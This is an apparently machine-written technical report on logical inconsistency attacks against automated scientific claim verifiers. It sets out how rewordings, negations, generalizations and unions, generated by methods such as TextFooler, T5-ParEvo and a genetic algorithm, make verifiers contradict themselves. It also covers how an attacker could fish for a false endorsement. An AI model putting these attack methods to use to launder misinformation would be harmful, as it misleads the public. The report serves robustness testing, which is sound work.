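# Logical inconsistency attacks on automated scientific claim verification

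## What a scientific claim verifier does and when its verdicts contradict each other

A logical inconsistency attack is an attempt to make an automated fact-checking system return verdicts that cannot all be right. This report covers attacks on scientific claim verifiers, which take a claim, search the research literature for evidence and return a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The attacker changes something that does not affect the correct verdict, most often the claim's wording. If a verifier supports a claim in one wording and refutes it in another with the same meaning, a tester knows that at least one verdict is wrong, even without knowing which.

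Wadden, Lin and colleagues introduced scientific claim verification as a research task in *Fact or Fiction* (2020), during the first wave of COVID-19 papers, when neither researchers nor the public could keep up with new findings. Layne, Ratul and colleagues showed that rephrasing a claim could reverse the verdicts of leading verifiers in *Analyzing Robustness of Automatic Scientific Claim Verification Tools against Adversarial Rephrasing Attacks* (2024). Islam, Ellison and colleagues went beyond rephrasing in *Inconsistent Reasoning Attacks to Identify Weaknesses in Automatic Scientific Claim Verification Tools* (2025). They define an attack as occurring whenever the verdict on an altered claim is logically inconsistent with the verdict on the original.

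### One claim through the pipeline

*The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) traces the search step for the claim that women who carry the APOE4 gene variant have a reduced risk of Alzheimer's disease. The search covers 500,000 abstracts, five of which contain evidence on the question.

Simpler verifiers use the text of the claim as the search query. A ranking method then orders the abstracts by how well they match it. BM25, a standard formula based on shared words, put the five abstracts at positions 7, 67, 141, 163 and 838. A neural re-ranker, which is a language model trained to score relevance, put them at 1, 2, 8, 16 and 302. Verifiers pass only the top-ranked abstracts to the next step. With a cut-off of three, BM25 would deliver none of the five abstracts and the re-ranker would deliver two. With a cut-off of ten, BM25 would deliver one and the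 re-ranker three. A good part of the outcome therefore depends on the search method and the claim's wording, before any component has compared the claim with a finding.

The verifier next selects rationales, the sentences that bear on the claim. The passages it retrieved and used for one verdict are its evidence set. Finally, a model compares the claim with that evidence. The verdict should be "refuted" if a sentence reports that women with the variant developed the disease more often than other women, and "not enough information" if the abstracts contain nothing relevant.

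Each step introduces errors. Wadden and colleagues scored their own system by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scored 39.5 for finding the correct sentences and labelling them. The score rose to 63.2 when it was given the correct sentences from the abstracts it had retrieved, and to 79.9 when it was also given the correct abstracts. Where retrieval had worked, the remaining errors included claims that depend on the direction of an effect, such as whether blocking an enzyme raises or lowers fat production, and findings stated as a hazard ratio.

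### What a label says about a claim

SciFact is one of two datasets that recur in tests of scientific verifiers. Wadden and colleagues released it when they introduced the task. It has 1,409 claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. Annotators rewrote citation sentences from biomedical papers as short claims about a single finding. Because papers mostly cite work that agrees with them, an expert then negated some of the claims so that the dataset would include claims the evidence refutes. The labels are supports, refutes and no information. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) still presents SciFact as the benchmark that established the task, alongside SciFact-Open and CliniFact. SciFact-Open extends the collection to 500,000 abstracts and contains the APOE4 claim, while CliniFact covers clinical research.

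The other dataset, HealthVer, comes from *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2021). Its 1,855 claims about COVID-19 come from search-engine snippets, so they resemble what people write on the web. They are vaguer than SciFact's claims and often contain several facts in one sentence. The annotators paired the claims with statements from paper abstracts and labelled each of the 14,330 pairs "supports", "refutes" or "neutral".

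In both datasets, each label applies to a claim paired with a piece of evidence. The label records what that evidence shows about the claim, not whether the claim is true. Wadden and colleagues chose this narrower task because settling the truth of a scientific claim takes a systematic review by a team of experts. A false claim can therefore be correctly labeled "Supported" if the study used as evidence was small or mistaken. We can write the verdict on claim c given evidence set E as v(c, E). Much confusion about contradictory verdicts comes from ignoring the evidence set each verdict depends on.

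### Three designs

The oldest design is the trained classifier, a fairly small language model that learns from claims with known labels. VeriSci, which Wadden and colleagues published with SciFact, retrieves the three abstracts closest to the claim by weighted word overlap. One model then selects sentences from these abstracts, and another labels the claim from those sentences alone.

That restriction can remove the context that gives a sentence its meaning. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. A sentence in one abstract reports no evidence against using ibuprofen, but only the surrounding text connects it to COVID-19. The MultiVerS system processes the claim together with the title and the whole abstract, predicts a label from all of this text, and then selects sentences that fit the label. It retrieves ten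 abstracts per claim, using BM25 followed by a neural re-ranker. Its F1 score for labelling SciFact abstracts was 72.5, compared with 47.4 for VeriSci. Both systems label each abstract separately, so a tester who wants one verdict per claim has to decide how to combine the labels.

In a retrieval-augmented verifier, a general-purpose language model decides the verdict. The version that Islam and colleagues tested converts the claim and every abstract in the collection into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, then gives Llama 3.1 the claim and the abstracts whose vectors are nearest to it. It needs no training on labelled claims. Its accuracy on SciFact was 79.3%, against 90.4% for MultiVerS, but the comparison used SciFact's development set, on which the developers of MultiVerS had tuned part of its training. Other verifiers of this type search the open web with queries that the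 language model writes. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) judge such systems much harder to fool with misspellings and swapped words than trained classifiers are. But the language model's interpretation of the claim affects the search as well as the verdict, so a change of wording can cause errors at either step.

Agentic verifiers divide the work among several language-model steps. SciTrue (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) rewrites an unclear claim into a well-formed one and searches Semantic Scholar, an index of over 214 million papers. It extracts the most pertinent sentence from each relevant article and records whether that sentence supports or refutes the claim, and whether it does so fully or only conditionally, for instance because the study used mice. It then writes a summary and a verdict, and splits the claim into sub-claims, each with its own sources. Splitting a claim,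 checking the parts and combining the results is called decomposition. SciTrue lists the sub-claims beside its verdict but bases the verdict on the evidence as a whole, so the two can disagree. Its scale runs from "fully supported" to "not supported", and must be translated before a test because "not supported" could mean either refuted or not enough information.

Tan and colleagues had two annotators check SciTrue's output on 60 claims and found that 97.8% of its verdicts correctly reflected its own summaries. This is a good result for faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether a reworded claim would have produced the same summary.

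### Three kinds of contradiction

Whether two verdicts contradict each other depends on how the claims are related. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the drug lowered blood pressure in men and in women" entails "the drug lowered blood pressure in women". Statements that entail each other are equivalent. An entailment model is trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, a task known as natural language inference. A verifier's verdict step is similar, with the evidence as the first text and the claim as the second. Testers also use a separate entailment model to check that a rewritten claim keeps its meaning. Layne and colleagues required the original and rewritten claims to entail each other. They also required the rewritten claim to keep the original's technical terms, because entailment models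 often make errors with such terms.

Contradictions between related claims are the simplest to produce. One claim in the tests by Layne and colleagues was that antimicrobial agents are less effective due to the pressure of antimicrobial usage. Moving the "due to" phrase to the front of the sentence doesn't change its meaning, but a verifier may support one version and refute the other. The reordered sentence is an altered claim, which is a rewritten claim whose correct verdict follows from that of the original. It is a valid attack if the verifier's verdict changes when the correct verdict does not. Replacing "less effective" with "more effective" reverses the correct verdict, so the verifier should change its verdict too. A verifier can also contradict itself on related claims that are not equivalent, for example by supporting a general statement about white blood cells and refuting the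 same statement about neutrophils, which are white blood cells. The consistency rules, which define which verdicts are compatible, therefore have to account for the direction of entailment.

A verifier can also contradict itself over a claim and its sub-claims. The SciFact paper gives an example of a compound claim: airborne droplets carrying the coronavirus can travel at least six feet and can remain in the air for three hours. If a verifier supports the whole claim but refutes the part about distance, the verdicts cannot both be right. Labelling the whole "supported" and one part "not enough information" seems just as inconsistent, since evidence for a conjunction has to cover both parts. However, HealthVer's annotators labelled a claim with several facts as supported if the evidence backed one fact and was neutral on the others. A verifier trained on HealthVer would thus learn to break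 this rule, and any violation a tester found would reflect the training labels as much as the model.

A verifier can also return opposite verdicts on the same claim when it is given different evidence sets. HealthVer contains the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. One study, covering 51 countries, found no correlation between vitamin D levels and recovery or death, and the annotators labelled it as refuting the claim. Another found more positive tests among people who were probably deficient, and the annotators labelled it as supporting the claim. In the notation above, v(c, E₁) is "refuted" and v(c, E₂) is "supported". Both verdicts can be correct because the studies' findings conflict, and a verifier that displays both studies shows this conflict. VeriSci did so when Wadden and colleagues ran it on claims about COVID-19. For the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir, it returned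 one abstract in support and one against.

A single verdict given without its evidence is a problem when it depends on which few abstracts the search happened to return. Rewording a claim changes the search query, so two wordings of the same claim can get contradictory verdicts because the verifier retrieved different abstracts. To tell whether a contradiction comes from the search or from how the verifier judges the evidence, a tester has to look at the evidence sets or hold them fixed.

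### Who gains, and what they need

Someone who wants to spread a false claim can submit different wordings until the verifier endorses one, then publish that wording with the endorsement attached. Layne and colleagues warn that verifiers could in this way lend legitimacy to the misinformation they are meant to stop. The attacker needs only one wrong endorsement, and each attempt adds another chance of getting it. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly endorsed, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one wrong endorsement. The true figure will differ because verdicts on different wordings of the same claim are not independent.

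An attacker may instead want a true finding rejected. If a study has shown that a company's product is harmful, the company would gain from a verdict of "refuted" and might settle for "not enough information". The tester follows the same procedure as both attackers, but earlier and with permission, and can use the successful wordings to train the verifier.

All three can work with black-box access, meaning they submit claims and read the outputs without seeing inside the system. Attacks on scientific verifiers almost have to work this way. Many attacks on language models calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output, but that calculation fails when a search step picks a handful of abstracts from thousands. The three differ in which outputs they need, though. The attack by Islam and colleagues ranks its candidate claims by the verifier's confidence score, which a public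 service might not reveal.

An attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute system. Layne and colleagues considered this unrealistic for scientific verifiers because their intended substitute, a model open to that kind of calculation, could not imitate retrieval from a large database. Ou and colleagues used a complete fact-checking system as the substitute, and the general, non-scientific claims they developed on it also fooled other systems.

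*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known attacks by what the attacker changes. Of the 53 attacks in the survey, 38 alter or invent the claim and 13 alter the evidence, for example by poisoning, or placing false passages in the collection that the verifier searches. The other two construct new pairs of claim and evidence in which the facts change but the evidence still supports or refutes the claim as before. These pairs expose models that have learned to react to phrases such as "did not" without weighing the evidence. Rewordings and compound claims are attacks on the claim, which require the least access. Opposite verdicts from different evidence sets may result from an attack on the evidence, or may occur without any attack. Most of the claim attacks in the survey were tested on FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia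 content, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would work on biomedical abstracts.

### Measuring the damage

Two numbers appear in most reports of such attacks. Both require claims whose correct verdicts are known.

attack success rate = initially correct verdicts that the attack turns wrong ÷ all initially correct verdicts

accuracy under attack = claims still judged correctly after the attack ÷ all test claims

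Suppose a verifier judges 40 of 50 claims correctly, and an attack on those 40 turns 10 verdicts wrong. The attack success rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Accuracy under attack is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. When the attacker leaves alone the claims that the verifier already gets wrong, the two are linked:

accuracy under attack = accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

Here that is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

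Attack success rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that an attack turns wrong, while accuracy under attack is measured over all claims. Islam and colleagues report success rates on SciFact of 67.65% against MultiVerS and 77.18% against their retrieval-augmented verifier. Both percentages correspond to 115 verdicts turned wrong, out of the 188 development-set claims labeled supports or refutes. The rate is higher for the retrieval-augmented verifier because it started with 149 correct verdicts, compared with 170 for MultiVerS. Accuracy under attack was 29.26% for MultiVerS and 18.09% for the retrieval-augmented verifier, and this gap comes entirely from the number of verdicts each had right before the attack.

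Neither number measures consistency directly. If a verifier is wrong about the original claim and right about an equivalent rewording, its verdicts contradict each other, but the attack success rate excludes the case because the first verdict was wrong. A verifier that labeled every claim "supported" would have an attack success rate of zero against rewordings that keep the meaning.

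## Deciding which verdicts can stand together

To count contradictions directly, a tester needs consistency rules, and nearly all of them follow from one principle about entailment. Suppose that claim A entails claim B and that a verifier judges both against the same evidence set E. Evidence that supports A then also supports B, and evidence that refutes B also refutes A:

if v(A, E) = supported, then v(B, E) = supported

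if v(B, E) = refuted, then v(A, E) = refuted

In the blood-pressure example, A is the claim about men and women, and B is the claim about women. A trial that establishes A also establishes B, and a trial that refutes B also refutes A. The second inference follows from the first because refuting a claim amounts to supporting its negation, and if A entails B, the negation of B entails the negation of A.

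Support for B does not imply support for A. If the drug worked only in women, the trial supports B and refutes A. Three labels for two claims give nine pairs of verdicts, and the principle rules out three of them: A supported with B refuted, A supported with B "not enough information", and A "not enough information" with B refuted. It rules out the last pair because evidence that refutes the claim about women also refutes the claim about men and women.

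### What "supported" has to mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) discusses the first half of the principle as the special consequence condition, which Carl Hempel proposed in the 1940s as a requirement on any theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. The condition holds if "supported" means that the evidence makes a claim probable enough, because B can never be less probable than a claim that entails it. It can fail if "supported" means only that the evidence makes a claim more probable than before. In the encyclopedia's example, news that one company's revenue rose makes it more likely that every company in its sector grew, since the whole sector may be expanding. Growth at every company entails growth at any particular competitor, but the same news can make that competitor's growth less likely, since the first company may have taken its customers.

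SciFact's standard is strict enough for the principle to apply. Wadden and colleagues required that an expert could reasonably judge the sentences justifying a label to imply the claim. A verifier uses a looser standard if it counts any encouraging result as support, such as a promising experiment in mice for a claim about patients. A tester should establish which standard a verifier uses before calling its verdicts inconsistent.

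### Negation under three labels

For equivalent claims, the principle applies in both directions, so their verdicts must match. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines negation consistency for true-or-false answers as the requirement that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. A verifier with a third label can leave both undecided. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a map in which negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "unknown" unchanged. The same map works for "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", because evidence that settles a claim also settles its negation.

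A verifier can satisfy the negation rule and still be wrong, because it passes if it answers "unknown" to both a claim and its negation. Huang and colleagues separate statements that the premises leave open from those the model calls "unknown" even though the premises settle them. When the prompt allowed no written reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" for 41.5% of the statements that the premises settled, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 72.6%.

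The rule also depends on what the labels mean. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a test set in which "refute" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that lack substantive evidence, on the grounds that a scientific claim carries the burden of proof. Under that definition, a claim nobody has studied and its negation can both correctly receive "refute", and a tester who applied the negation map would wrongly report an error.

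Most of the negated claims in SciFact reverse the direction of an effect, so they aren't logical negations of the original claims. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia". These two claims cannot both be true, but both are false if the count makes no difference. A verifier can consistently refute both, and it contradicts itself only if it supports one without refuting the other.

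The rules for two claims judged on the same evidence are as follows.

| Relation between A and B | A supported: B must be | A refuted: B must be | A not enough information: B must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are equivalent | supported | refuted | not enough information |
| A entails B | supported | any verdict | supported or not enough information |
| B entails A | any verdict | refuted | refuted or not enough information |
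| B is the negation of A | refuted | supported | not enough information |
| A and B exclude each other but can both be false | refuted | any verdict | refuted or not enough information |

### Compound claims

The conjunction "A and B" entails each of its parts, and each part entails the disjunction "A or B". Refuting one part therefore refutes the conjunction, and supporting one part supports the disjunction.

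The hard case is a compound claim whose parts both lack sufficient evidence. Suppose a study shows that a protein binds to exactly one of two receptors, but not which one. The correct verdict for both "it binds to the first receptor" and "it binds to the second receptor" is "not enough information". But the study refutes the claim that the protein binds to both and supports the claim that it binds to at least one. A system that checks the parts separately and returns "not enough information" whenever neither part is settled will get both compound claims wrong.

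| Verdicts on the two parts | "A and B" must be | "A or B" must be |
|---|---|---|
| both supported | supported* | supported |
| one supported, one not enough information | not enough information* | supported |
| one supported, one refuted | refuted | supported |
| both not enough information | not enough information or refuted | not enough information or supported |
| one refuted, one not enough information | refuted | not enough information* |
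| both refuted | refuted | refuted* |

The four entries with an asterisk also assume that evidence which supports two claims separately supports them together. This holds when the evidence implies the claims, but it can fail when "supported" means "probable enough". If a verifier supports claims at 90% or above, two independent claims at 92% each qualify, but their conjunction has a probability of about 85% and does not. The verifier can then legitimately return "not enough information" for the conjunction, but not "refuted", because the conjunction's probability is at least 84% even if the claims are dependent. Probability thresholds also make the other three entries less strict. If the verifier refutes claims at 10% or below, it refutes the conjunction of two independent claims at 90% and 11% without refuting either claim.

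*The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* points out that the assumption fails completely if "supported" only means "more probable than before". In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the failure of antibiotics makes each of several viral diagnoses more likely, even though the diagnoses may exclude one another.

### The six alterations and their conditions

Islam and colleagues used an evolutionary search to generate attacks that alter claims in six ways. Each kind of alteration should preserve the original claim's verdict, and some apply only to claims with a particular verdict.

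| Alteration | What changes | Original verdict required | Entailment required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | the wording | none specified | both directions |
| Negation | a term becomes its negated opposite, or a double negative is added | none specified | both directions |
| Generalization | a specific term becomes a broader category | refuted | altered claim entails original |
| Vague wording | a precise term becomes less precise | supported | original entails altered claim |
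| General-to-specific | a general term becomes a narrower one | supported | original entails altered claim |
| Union | a supported claim is joined to the original | refuted | altered claim entails original |

A supported verdict carries over to any claim the original entails, and a refuted verdict carries over to any claim that entails the original. Removing "positively" from "positively correlated" leaves a weaker claim, so evidence that supports the original also supports the altered claim. Refuting the original doesn't settle the altered claim, because a negative correlation would refute "positively correlated" but support "correlated". Adding a second claim with "and" produces a stronger claim, so refutation carries over but support does not.

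Generalization and vague wording both broaden a claim, and Islam and colleagues classify both as specific-to-general attacks, but they have opposite conditions because they depend on different readings of a statement about a category. Generalization works only if the statement covers every member of the category. For example, "all blood cells have a nucleus" entails "all white blood cells have a nucleus", so refuting the narrower claim refutes the broader one. Replacing a general term with a specific one relies on the same reading.

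### Broad categories

Readers often take a claim about a category to mean that it holds for some members of the category. Evidence that refutes "ivermectin reduces COVID-19 deaths" does not refute "drugs reduce COVID-19 deaths" in this sense, because other drugs do, including the steroid dexamethasone in patients who need oxygen. The narrow claim then entails the broad one, which is the reverse of what the condition for generalization assumes. One of the examples Islam and colleagues used to instruct their language model has the same flaw. It turns "breast cancer can be treated with surgery" into "cancer can be treated with surgery", which would remain true if surgery failed for breast cancer but worked for some other cancer.

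Their main example avoids the problem because it contains a "not". It broadens the refuted claim that white blood cells are not an important part of the immune system to the claim that blood cells are not an important part of it. Natural logic, which derives entailments from relations between the phrases of a sentence, explains why this works. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) illustrates this with "sports" and "table tennis". Playing table tennis entails playing a sport, but "not" reverses the direction, so not playing any sport entails not playing table tennis. A tester who generalizes claims automatically therefore has to check for negation before deciding which verdict carries over.

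Numbers can also be read in more than one way. "Lowers risk by 30%" entails "lowers risk by 20%" if the latter means "by at least 20%", but the two claims can't both be true if it means "by exactly 20%". *TabVer* (2024), a method for checking claims against tables, has separate entailment rules for numerals read as "at least" in contexts that reverse entailment.

The choice of reading affects real test labels. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, had to label abstracts that were narrower or broader than the claim. They adopted the convention of FEVER, the Wikipedia dataset, which has four parts:

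- An abstract that supports a special case of the claim counts as supporting the claim.
- An abstract that supports a generalization of the claim counts as not enough information.
- An abstract that refutes a special case of the claim counts as not enough information.
- An abstract that refutes a generalization of the claim counts as refuting the claim.

This convention uses the "some members" reading throughout, which contradicts two of the conditions set by Islam and colleagues. They expect evidence that refutes a specific claim to refute the general one, and evidence that supports a general claim to support the specific one. The convention gives "not enough information" in both cases, so a verifier that had learned it perfectly would appear to fail both kinds of attack.

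Such cases are common. In a sample of 206 claim-abstract pairs from SciFact-Open, annotators found 53 abstracts more specific than the claim, 18 more general and 20 about something closely related. The convention is therefore likely to apply often when a test changes the breadth of a claim, so the tester should choose one reading for both the rule and the labels.

### Generic claims

A general claim may not hold in a specific case, even when the evidence fully supports the claim. Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, uses the standard example that people accept "birds fly" although penguins don't. Linguists call such sentences generics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, they express a generalization without indicating how many members of a category have the property. Some generics allow exceptions, but others, such as "dogs are mammals", don't.

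In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model contradicted itself by agreeing that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, then denying that a magpie has wings. The same pattern of answers is correct when a model agrees that a penguin is a bird and that a bird can fly, then denies that a penguin can fly. A tester therefore cannot tell from the form of the sentences whether the answers are inconsistent.

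*Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that an important class of scientific generalizations are generics, though philosophers have usually treated them as laws that hold other things being equal. If so, general-to-specific alterations are risky for the claims that scientific verifiers check. A trial may support "the vaccine prevents infection" without supporting the same claim about people with suppressed immune systems, who may not have taken part. Islam and colleagues' neutrophil alteration has a related weakness. A category as a whole can be an important part of the immune system even if one of its subcategories contributes little.

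### Opposites, paraphrases and unions

Islam and colleagues treat changing "increases" to "does not decrease" as a negation that preserves meaning. The altered claim is weaker, because it is also true when nothing changes. If a study finds a rise, both claims are supported, and if it finds a fall, both are refuted. If it shows that nothing changed, "increases" is refuted and "does not decrease" is supported. A verifier that returns those two verdicts is right, but the attack would count the difference between them as a success. The attack should therefore use this alteration only when the original claim is supported.

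This alteration confuses two relations that natural logic calls negation and alternation. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (2024) defines them by treating phrases as sets. Two phrases that do not overlap are negations if together they cover every possibility, and alternations if they leave some uncovered. "Increases" and "decreases" are alternations, because "stays the same" lies outside both. *ProoFVer* (2021), a fact-checking system built on natural logic, distinguishes the two relations for this reason. If a claim calls a book a short story, evidence that it "is not a short story" is a negation, while evidence that it "is a novel" is an alternation. Both refute the claim, but a tester can infer one phrase from the falsity of the other only when the two are negations.

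*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) notes that a double negative, "not not x", does not necessarily mean x. For instance, a side effect that is "not uncommon" need not be common.

The published paraphrase example also changes the meaning. The original claim says that white blood cells are positively correlated with detection and good for healing, and the paraphrase deletes the part about detection. Deleting one part of a conjunction leaves a weaker claim, which could still be supported even if the evidence refuted the original because of the deleted part.

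The union example has a factual error. Islam and colleagues join a supported claim about white blood cells to "neutrophils are not a type of red blood cell", which they describe as the refuted half. But that statement is true, because neutrophils are white blood cells, as their description of the general-to-specific attack confirms. Both halves are therefore true, and a verifier with adequate evidence should support the combined claim. The rule for unions is sound, but applying it to this example would penalize a correct verdict.

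A union can also add something that neither half contained. One altered claim in their paper uses "which" to join a statement about the enzyme PPM1D to one about the protein BCL-2, so that the first effect appears to cause the second. The conjunction rule covers "A and B", so evidence that supports only A and B gives no reason under that rule to expect support for "A, which leads to B".

### The same evidence for both claims

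Every entry in the tables applies only when the verifier judges both claims on the same evidence set. The equivalence rule compares v(c₁, E) with v(c₂, E). It does not cover v(c₁, E₁) and v(c₂, E₂), which can rightly differ when studies conflict, as they do on vitamin D and COVID-19. Of the 81 SciFact-Open claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 have at least one that supports the claim and one that contradicts it.

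Some of these conflicts come from the labelling convention. Most of the evidence refutes the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract suggests a lower risk of thyroid cancer, and the convention counts that abstract as support. On the "every member" reading, it would not support the general claim and the conflict would disappear. Wadden and colleagues found that such mismatches between a general claim and more specific evidence often explained conflicts in the dataset.

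Even when the evidence is held fixed, it can support both a claim and its negation if it contains contradictory premises. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the premises do not contradict one another. Without that assumption, a tester needs to know how the verifier reports a conflict. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives annotators a separate label for conflicting evidence with no clear resolution and reserves "insufficient evidence" for evidence that is missing or only weakly relevant. Under the negation rule, a conflict about a claim is also a conflict about its negation. A verifier with only three labels may report the conflict as "not enough information" or weigh one side more heavily, but it should treat the claim and its negation in the same way.

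### Writing a rule and trying to break it

A tester can find most of these failures before running any claims through the verifier. The rule that "increases" and "does not decrease" must receive the same verdict shows how.

1. Write down what each label means for this verifier, including what it returns for missing evidence, conflicting evidence and a finding of no effect. Suppose here that a well-established finding of no effect refutes "increases".
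2. State the rule with its evidence set and its direction. The draft is v("increases", E) = v("does not decrease", E), which requires entailment both ways.
3. Look for a situation in which one claim is true and the other false. For effects, try a rise, a fall and no change. For categories, try an unusual member and decide whether the claim covers all members, some of them or the typical ones. For compounds, try true parts with a false link between them.
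4. Assign the correct verdicts by hand for a study that supports the original, one that refutes it and one that leaves it open. No change breaks the draft, because the correct verdicts are "refuted" and "supported". An inconclusive study can break it too, if it rules out a fall without establishing a rise.
5. Narrow the rule until the counterexamples no longer break it. The version that survives is: if v("increases", E) = supported, then v("does not decrease", E) = supported.
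6. Apply the narrowed rule to related claims that people have already labelled on the same evidence. If the human labels break it, find out whether the annotators made a mistake or followed another convention, as they did for compound claims in HealthVer and for broad claims in SciFact-Open.
7. Give the rule and several altered claims to someone who knows the subject but has not seen the verifier's verdicts, and ask for a counterexample. A subject expert would have caught the neutrophil error. Keep any counterexample with the rule, so that later changes can be checked against it.

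## Producing altered claims that change the verdict

With a sound consistency rule, a tester can work out which verdict an altered claim should receive, but still has to find altered claims that the verifier gets wrong. Search programs rewrite a claim, submit the new version to the verifier and use its output to choose the next change.

### Swapping single words

Researchers wrote the first such programs for general text classifiers. PWWS (2019), TextFooler (2020) and BAE (2020) mainly replace one word at a time.

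TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's probability for its verdict changes. It takes the word with the largest effect, finds the closest synonyms by comparing numerical vectors for word meaning, and removes those that are a different part of speech. It then scores how similar each altered sentence is to the original. If any altered sentences change the verdict, TextFooler returns whichever of those is most similar to the original. Otherwise it moves on to the next most important word. PWWS also targets influential words but takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. BAE replaces a word with a blank, or inserts a blank beside it, and has a language model fill the blank.

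These methods distort scientific claims because the words that most affect the verdict are often technical terms, such as the names of drugs, diseases and enzymes, which rarely have true synonyms. When Layne and colleagues ran several such attacks on SciFact claims, TextFooler turned "new brain metastases" into "new drain metastases". BAE took a claim that blood-pressure drugs can cut the risk of cardiovascular events by a third and replaced "cut" with "exceeded". BERT-Attack, a similar method, replaced "lower" with "greater" in a claim about suicide rates after miscarriage, so a verifier that reverses its verdict on that claim is right to do so. A language model filling a gap tends to produce words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

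On VeriSci, BAE changed the verdict on 242 claims, more than any other attack in the comparison, but only 29 of its altered claims kept the technical terms and passed a check for entailment in both directions. TextFooler changed the verdict on 229 claims, and 88 of its altered claims met both conditions. An attack can therefore rank first by changed verdicts because it distorts claims the most. All the altered claims from TextFooler and BAE that a biologist accepted as valid replaced an everyday word with a synonym, such as "high" with "elevated", so they did not test how the verifier handles a different sentence structure.

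### Training a paraphraser against the verifier

T5-ParEvo, the attack that Layne and colleagues published in 2024, rewrites whole sentences. It uses T5, a language model that turns one text into another, in a version that had already learned to paraphrase. Layne and colleagues first trained it on 45,952 sentences from SciFact, hiding 15% of the text for the model to restore, so that it would handle scientific vocabulary better. The attack then repeats five steps:

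1. The paraphraser writes several new versions of every claim in the set.
2. The verifier judges each version, and the program keeps those whose verdict differs from the original's.
3. A filter discards any version that changes a technical term or fails the two-way entailment check.
4. The program adds the surviving pairs of original and altered claims to a growing collection.
5. A fresh copy of the paraphraser trains on the whole collection and replaces the old one.

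The loop runs for up to 50 rounds and needs only the verifier's verdicts, whereas TextFooler and PWWS also need its probabilities. The paraphraser can also learn to reuse changes that worked on other claims, such as moving a "due to" phrase to the front. Layne and colleagues also tried generating 400 paraphrases per claim without retraining, but this succeeded on only about as many claims as the first round of the loop.

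The extra scientific training also seems to matter. The attack succeeded on 155 claims against VeriSci with it and on only 14 without it. But the comparison removed this training from both the paraphraser and the filter's entailment model, so some of the difference may come from the filter accepting different claims rather than from a better attack.

The table counts the original claims for which each attack found at least one altered claim that changed the verdict. ARSJoint is a third verifier, which learns retrieval, sentence selection and labelling together.

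| Verifier | T5-ParEvo | TextFooler, all | TextFooler, passing T5-ParEvo's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSci | 155 | 229 | 88 |
| MultiVerS | 114 | 147 | 61 |
| ARSJoint | 139 | 212 | 72 |

This comparison favours T5-ParEvo because it was trained against the same filter that judges both attacks. It also returns many altered claims per original, while TextFooler returns one. T5-ParEvo still did better on VeriSci when the biologist reviewed the results, accepting 73 of its 155 successes and 15 of TextFooler's 229. Nearly half of the accepted T5-ParEvo claims replaced an entire phrase, and about one in nine restructured the sentence.

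Layne and colleagues do not report how many claims each verifier classified correctly before the attacks, so the counts cannot be converted into attack success rates. MultiVerS was probably the most robust, since it had the fewest changed verdicts despite being the most accurate of the three.

Layne and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the altered claims that had worked on VeriSci, without any retrieved evidence. For 68 of the 155 original claims, at least one altered version changed ChatGPT's answer. They did not measure how often ChatGPT changed its answer when asked the same question twice, so the share of these changes caused by the rewording is unknown.

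Testers now have little reason to train a paraphraser, because a general language model can rewrite claims when instructed to. Later attacks still repeatedly rewrite a claim, query the verifier and use the result.

### Searching with six kinds of alteration

Islam and colleagues gave the rewriting to Llama 3.1 and added the logical alterations described in the previous section. Their program is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, varies them and retains the best. It handles one claim at a time:

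1. **Start.** The population contains only the original claim. Its label determines which alterations the program may use, under the conditions in the previous section.
2. **Mutation.** The program picks a random claim from the population and a random permitted alteration, and Llama writes the new claim. For a union, the program first fetches a related claim from the dataset to add to it. It repeats this step N times, where N is the population size.
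3. **Self-reflection.** Before a new claim goes to the verifier, Llama evaluates it against the aim of the attack. If the claim falls short, Llama revises it, up to a set number of times.
4. **Crossover.** The program picks two claims from the population, and Llama combines parts of both into one. This step also runs N times.
5. **Selection.** The program ranks the candidates using the verifier's confidence scores and keeps the top N for the next round.
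6. **Stop.** The search ends as soon as a new claim receives a different verdict, or after R rounds.

Crossover is the least controlled step because Llama combines parts of two parent claims, and no consistency rule covers a claim that takes its subject from one parent and its effect from the other. Joining the two whole claims with "and" would be safe if both parents were valid. If the original claim is supported, it entails both parents and therefore their conjunction. If the original is refuted, each parent entails it, and so does the conjunction.

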